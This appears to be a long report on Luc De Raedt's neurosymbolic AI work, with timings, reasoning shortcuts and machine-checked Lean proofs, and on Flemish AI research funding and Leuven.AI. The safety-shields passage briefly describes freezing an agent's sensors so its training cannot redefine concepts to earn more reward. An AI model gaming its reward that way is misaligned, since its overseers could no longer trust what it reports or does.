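| Digits per number | DeepProbLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.011 | 0.00056 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.041 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 132 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| 4 | no figure | 196 | 54 |

For single digits, DeepLog on a GPU is about 11,000 times as fast as DeepProbLog, mostly because of better software rather than the GPU. But the GPU version becomes about 350 times slower when going from three digits to four, so faster hardware raises the limit on problem size but doesn't remove it.

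Specialised methods do better on problems whose structure they can use. For example, adding numbers column by column and carrying needs a far smaller circuit, and *DeepProofLog* (2025) uses this method in its tests. Derkinderen and colleagues warn that not every problem has such a shortcut.

The results so far are a theory, working software and tests on small benchmark tasks. The 2026 software paper repeats the timings from 2025 and adds no new application. DeepLog may well make research on neurosymbolic AI easier, but its results don't yet show that the approach improves the trustworthiness of systems people use.

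### Right answers from wrong concepts

A second objection, which De Raedt also concedes, is that the network inside a neurosymbolic system is as opaque as any other. He said in the interview that a proof naturally explains the logical part but doesn't let him look deep inside the network. In the digit example, "1 + 2" explains the answer 3 but not why the network classified the first image as a 1.

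This is a problem because the concepts in the proof may not mean what people take them to mean, as a group based mainly at the University of Trento in Italy has shown. In a reasoning shortcut, a system follows all its rules and gives correct answers but has learned the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that always mistakes one for the other will still stop every time, but its explanations will be false, and the mistake becomes dangerous if the rules change. If an ambulance may pass a red light when no pedestrian is in the way, for example, the same network could drive it into a pedestrian it had classified as a red light.

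The digit example has a shortcut as well. If every training pair consists of a 1 and a 2, a network that reads each 1 as a 2 and each 2 as a 1 still gets a sum of 3. One pair of 1s would expose the error, since the network would answer 4 instead of 2. More varied data can therefore help, but shortcuts can arise even with abundant, clean data and complete, correct rules, because the training examples include only the final answer and not the concepts behind it.

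*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) proves that shortcuts affect DeepProbLog and argues that they affect most other designs trained only on final answers. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), the Trento group identified four conditions that lead to shortcuts and concluded that they cast doubt on the "trustworthiness and interpretability" of existing systems. Shortcuts are a more serious problem for De Raedt's programme than slow inference because they undermine the explanations that are supposed to justify trust.

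One proposed remedy is to make the network reconstruct the original image from its concepts, but in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) a network did this and still learned the wrong concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes using prototypes, or typical examples of each concept. The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts by hand, but this brings back some of the labelling work that DeepProbLog was attractive for avoiding.

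The shields show that this can be worthwhile. Yang and colleagues trained their sensors separately, on generated images, and kept them fixed while the agent learned. The agent's training therefore could not change what the sensors counted as "fire" or "grass" in ways that earned more reward. The sensors can still be wrong, but people can test them directly.

### Language models and machine-checked proofs

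In the September 2025 interview, De Raedt was pleased that neurosymbolic AI had become fashionable but wary of the hype, which he expected to peak within two to five years. He said people use the term for many different things and will be disappointed if they take it for a universal solution. He also did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the next few years, though some of his students disagreed.

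Early in his career he grew pessimistic about programs that write programs, and he never believed he would see such programs work in his lifetime. He said language models now wrote programs very well, if not perfectly, but he thought they still lacked reliable logical reasoning. He said it would be "cool" to use them to build proof systems that came with guarantees, but "that's not happening yet".

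On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a result on the Fourier transform, the calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, from 1965, takes about n log n operations for n samples. OpenAI proved that in the usual theoretical model the minimum is about n times the square root of log n. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Within a day, a blogger known as Ikesan had rebuilt the Lean version on a Mac in about four hours. Ikesan found no unfinished steps or added assumptions, and the checker rejected a deliberately altered version of the theorem.

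Cook (2026) noted in September, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, that OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow came with a Lean proof, as did quite a few other recent results by AI.

On one reading, De Raedt was right about the main point, that neural and symbolic systems are worth combining. A neural system found the proofs and a symbolic one guaranteed they were correct, so people can trust the result without trusting or understanding the model. This demonstrates the value of the combination much more strongly than anything in digit addition or Pacman.

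The other reading is less favourable to his programme. Lean is separate from the language model. It needs no neural predicates or probabilities, and it can check a finished proof without access to the network that wrote it. This arrangement is much closer to the position of Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, who spoke at the same 2024 workshop as De Raedt. Kautz argued in the workshop proceedings, edited by Nerode and Liu, that giving a language model tools such as theorem provers was enough for a basic integration of the two kinds of thinking. The arrangement even passes De Raedt's special-case test, since the language model and the prover both remain complete, but it lacks the "deep interface" he wants to build between them.

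The second reading seems better for mathematics, but a proof checker can only help where people can state exactly what they want to prove. In the Fourier case, the formal statement is short and readable, and Maier found that it matches the paper. By contrast, no formal definition settles which pixels in a car's camera image are a pedestrian. De Raedt's group designed neural predicates for such problems, where the input is uncertain but the rules are clear. Reasoning shortcuts are the main obstacle there.

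## Leuven.AI and Flemish AI research policy

Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of northern Belgium, has helped fund De Raedt's research alongside the EU, including the work on safety shields and DeepLog. De Raedt also directs Leuven.AI, but there is much better evidence that Bart De Moor, an engineering professor at the same university, shaped how the region spends its AI money than that De Raedt did.

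### The institute

AI researchers at KU Leuven work in many faculties and departments. Leuven.AI started in 2018 to bring them together and to give outsiders a single point of contact, according to *Leuven.AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The university recognised it as an institute in January 2020. Media and Learning's *KU Leuven Institute for AI* dates the official launch to 2 March, presumably in 2020.

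*The KU Leuven Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Leuven.AI)*, an entry in the Flemish research database researchportal.be, lists four tasks for the institute: uniting the university's AI experts, helping them start joint research, contributing to teaching, and offering expertise on what AI can and can't do, including its ethical and legal implications. The institute's first scientific goal was to find and develop showcase applications of AI within KU Leuven.

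In a job advert, KU Leuven (2024) said Leuven.AI had more than 100 professors and 500 researchers from 11 faculties. Engineers and computer scientists are the largest group on Leuven.AI's list of *Members*, which also includes doctors, linguists, economists and a historian of the early modern period. A group called PhELSI deals with the philosophical, ethical, legal and social aspects of AI. Seven of its twelve listed members are from the law faculty and three are philosophers.

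### De Raedt and De Moor

As of late July 2026, De Raedt was director and the most senior of the executive committee's seven members. The membership list doesn't define his powers, but the other members' titles suggest he shared them widely. Tinne Tuytelaars was co-director for research policy, Tinne De Laet for educational policy and Roger Vergauwen for PhELSI. De Moor was co-director and "policy liaison". A separate steering committee consisted of eleven professors who led the institute's four research areas.

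Leuven.AI's own staff is only a manager and one administrator. The professors belong to their departments and mostly bring in their own grants, so the director probably coordinates and represents the institute more than he decides who gets research money.

De Moor ran the private offices of Belgian and Flemish ministers three times between 1991 and 2008, according to *Policy Work of Bart De Moor*, his own account on his KU Leuven department's website. The page also lists him as one of the architects and coordinators of the Flemish AI programme and as chairman since 2020 of the Flanders AI Academy, which trains researchers and professionals. His account fits with his title at Leuven.AI and with the slides in which he presented the programme in 2022.

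De Raedt's documented role in the Flemish programme is as a researcher. He may well also have advised De Moor informally, since they sit on the same committee.

### How the Flemish AI plan works

The Flemish government prepared its AI plan in 2018 with a study by the consultancy PwC, which compared Flanders with other countries, and a meeting of 130 people from government, business and research. Philippe Muyters, the minister for innovation, launched the plan in March 2019. The Brussels Times' *Flanders launches action plan on artificial intelligence* reported that he saw no hope of matching the scale or public budgets of the US or China. The government therefore chose to concentrate on fields where Flanders was already strong.

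The plan began on 1 July 2019 and has three parts. The budgets below are those that De Moor (2022), in *Vlaams AI Onderzoeksprogramma*, gave in his slides:

| Part | Yearly budget | Who runs it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | €12 million | imec, a research centre for chips and digital technology | basic research with a practical aim |
| Implementation | €15 million | VLAIO, the Flemish innovation and enterprise agency | getting companies to use AI |
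| Supporting policy | €5 million | several bodies, including the Flanders AI Academy | ethics, law, training and public awareness |

That adds up to €32 million. The Flemish government's official plan, *Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (2019), gives a total of €30 million but the same €12 million for research. Flanders thus planned to spend as much on AI research every year as TAILOR had for its 54 partners over its whole lifetime.

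The government pays the full cost of the research. It funds existing institutions rather than creating new ones. In the first cycle, these were the five Flemish universities, four strategic research centres including imec, and Sirris, a technology centre for industry. The money can pass through imec. In December 2022, for example, the Vlaamse Regering (2022) granted imec up to €1.1 million to divide among the partners in the AI and cybersecurity programmes, as partial compensation for rising wages.

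Choosing the topics is more complicated. The government's plan proposed four "challenges":

- data science that combines data with expert knowledge and that people can trust
- fast, energy-efficient AI on local devices
- systems of several independent agents that work together
- AI that communicates and reasons in a more human way

Flemish companies and international scientists were then to check the choice. Each challenge has a roadmap with milestones and trial applications. Every year, the programme's managers compare their work with the best abroad, industry and outside academics review it, and about 10% of the research is supposed to be replaced with new work. A steering group of at most twelve people, led by VLAIO and the government's innovation department, oversees the plan.

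No single professor could control this process. Imec is the most likely to have had unusual influence, since it coordinates the research programme, hires its manager and does some of the research. The government singled out imec's strength in distributed AI, which is the subject of the second challenge.

The arrangement also gave companies a say in the research, which the European Court of Auditors found missing from the EU's excellence networks.

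### Strong research, little use by companies

The consultancy Technopolis evaluated the plan for the Flemish government. In *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie*, van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues (2023) judged the research to be of high and often internationally leading quality. The programme had received about €55 million by the end of 2023, 73% of which went on staff. A panel of experts believed that the partners had achieved more together than they would have with separate grants, though this is informed opinion because nobody could observe what the same groups would have done without the programme.

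The results for companies were much weaker. The plan's overall aim was to stimulate digitalisation and the use of AI in business, but AI use as measured by the Flemish survey barely changed between 2021 and 2022. A single year is too short to show much, but companies also did not use all the available subsidies, and there were too few ways to turn research results into products. Some of the "toolboxes" researchers produced were just collections of code.

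Van der Graaf and colleagues also criticised the lack of targets. The research programme had set a goal for only one of its indicators, the number of different organisations taking part in publicly funded projects, and exceeded it easily. They pointed out that giving an impulse isn't really a measurable result. The steering group worked more as a sounding board than as a coordinator, and several members were often absent.

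They advised the government to continue the plan with measurable goals and to fund the research for five years at a time, with the last two years depending on a review in the third. They also recommended that the researchers hire seven software engineers to maintain their tools, which otherwise tend to stay prototypes. TAILOR had named the same weakness in its roadmap, so neither the European nor the Flemish programme had found a good way to put this kind of research into use.

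### The second cycle and its overlap with TAILOR

The research programme's second cycle runs from 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2028. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Flanders Artificial Intelligence Research program (FAIR)* lists eleven partners, one more than before, because the Flemish institute for agriculture, fisheries and food joined. More than 300 researchers take part. Five themes replaced the four challenges:

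- responsible AI
- human-centred AI
- sustainable AI, which should be both energy-efficient and powerful
- productive and data-efficient AI
- resilient AI, which should keep working well when its environment changes

The fourth theme is closest to De Raedt's work. It covers systems that need little data because they combine it with domain knowledge and expert experience, much as DeepProbLog learns faster when someone supplies the rule for addition. The second cycle is one of 98 projects on De Raedt's researchportal.be list, which confirms that he takes part but not that he leads any of the work.

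The first cycle had even clearer parallels with TAILOR. De Moor's slides divide the data science challenge into six topics, including "Integrating Learning and Reasoning" and "Trustworthy and Explainable AI". The government had described the challenge in March 2019, a year and a half before TAILOR began, and already wanted systems that used expert knowledge, explained their conclusions and gave guarantees on safety and privacy. The similarity probably comes from ideas that were common among researchers in the field, including De Raedt, rather than from Flanders taking its agenda from TAILOR.

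WP4 used these ideas to look for general ways to combine representations, and left out time and action. The Flemish researchers had to demonstrate their methods on practical problems, such as detecting epileptic seizures, predicting the length of hospital stays or working out when a machine needs maintenance. Several of these problems involve change over time. For research on single cells, the Flemish researchers also planned to add existing biological knowledge to what a system learns from data. TAILOR's healthcare experts proposed a similar use for rare diseases.

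The credits in the shields paper show that the two sources of money supported some of the same research by De Raedt. The Flemish government wanted this kind of overlap. It made finding EU money one of the programme manager's main tasks and planned to use the amount raised as a measure of success. The programme did well by that measure. The ratio of outside funding to Flemish subsidy rose from 2.5 to 3.4 between 2020 and 2022, though relatively little of the outside money was private.

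The overlap makes it harder to tell what either programme achieved. TAILOR and Flanders can both count the shields paper as a result, but De Raedt's group might have written it with funding from only one of them. Van der Graaf and colleagues warned the Flemish government that a paper by someone in a participating group isn't necessarily a result of the programme. The same caution applies to TAILOR's publication count.

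Van der Graaf and colleagues found that the Flemish programme cooperated little with AI programmes abroad and produced few papers with foreign co-authors. TAILOR existed largely to encourage such contacts, so it may have given De Raedt's group international contacts that the Flemish programme lacked.

### How much money the plan controls

The newest budget figures, for 2024, conflict. The text of the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note on Belgium, puts the cost of the whole Flemish AI plan at €35 million, but a table in the same note gives €35 million a year to the research programme alone. The text is more likely to be right, because the table's figure would leave no money for the plan's other parts, such as the AI Academy, which gets €1.1 million a year. The research programme's share is therefore probably well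 below €35 million.

Flanders spent another €118.5 million on AI in 2024 through its ordinary research and innovation grants. The plan made up less than a quarter of the total, so even the people who designed it influenced a fairly small part of Flemish AI spending.

About €22 million of the ordinary funding came from the Research Foundation – Flanders, which supports projects that researchers propose themselves. De Raedt has had such a project, on learning constraints with neurosymbolic AI, since January 2024. These grants depend on reviewers' assessment of the proposal, so he does not need a policy post to pursue his own ideas with one.

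### De Raedt's public statements

De Raedt has used his public position mainly to argue for a certain kind of research. When he won his ERC grant, a KU Leuven news release, distributed by Public (2024), introduced him as director of Leuven.AI. In it he said that language models such as ChatGPT "have no notion of logic or probability" and were therefore not reliable for every task.

The first claim was too strong even for the models of 2024, and it is far from true of the models that have since written machine-checked proofs. The second is still correct. Neither is a proposal for regulation. A grant announcement is a natural place for a researcher to explain why the field needs his project.

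His statement for CLAIRE's Brussels office came closer to policy, but it too was advice about research funding. He urged funders to support all AI techniques, not just deep learning. Leuven.AI has others who specialise in law, including Jan De Bruyne of the university's centre for IT law, who sits on the executive committee.

### Flanders within Belgium

Belgium divides responsibility for AI between the federal government and the regions. The federal government adopted a national plan in 2022 with nine broad aims, including cybersecurity and healthcare, while Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels each have their own AI strategy. In May 2024 the federal government set up two advisory bodies, one on general AI policy and one on the ethics of data and AI. When the OECD wrote its country note, the federal economics ministry was coordinating implementation of the EU's AI Act.

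Flemish research policy is therefore largely separate from the enforcement of AI law. De Raedt could have greatly influenced the Flemish programme without affecting how Belgium applies the Act.

The regions also duplicate some of each other's work. Wallonia's own alliance for trustworthy AI, TRAIL, brings together five universities and four research centres. Its main project has about €32 million for roughly five years and covers, among other subjects, trust mechanisms and ways to integrate AI models. These subjects overlap with those of TAILOR and the Flemish programme.

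Flanders has recently paid more attention to how its own administration uses AI. The Knowledge Centre Data & Society (Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij), which the Flemish plan funds, explains in *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat* that it worked with UNESCO and the government's AI Expertise Centre on a shared approach to AI governance for Flemish public bodies. Drimble's *Vlaanderen richt Hoge AI-raad op* reported in June 2026 that Flanders was setting up a High AI Council to advise the Flemish government on the use of AI in public services and its effects on the labour market. The research programme already addresses some of these topics. In 2022, De Moor listed public employment services among its applications, and van der Graaf and colleagues noted that the plans for the second cycle put more emphasis on the role of AI in governance.
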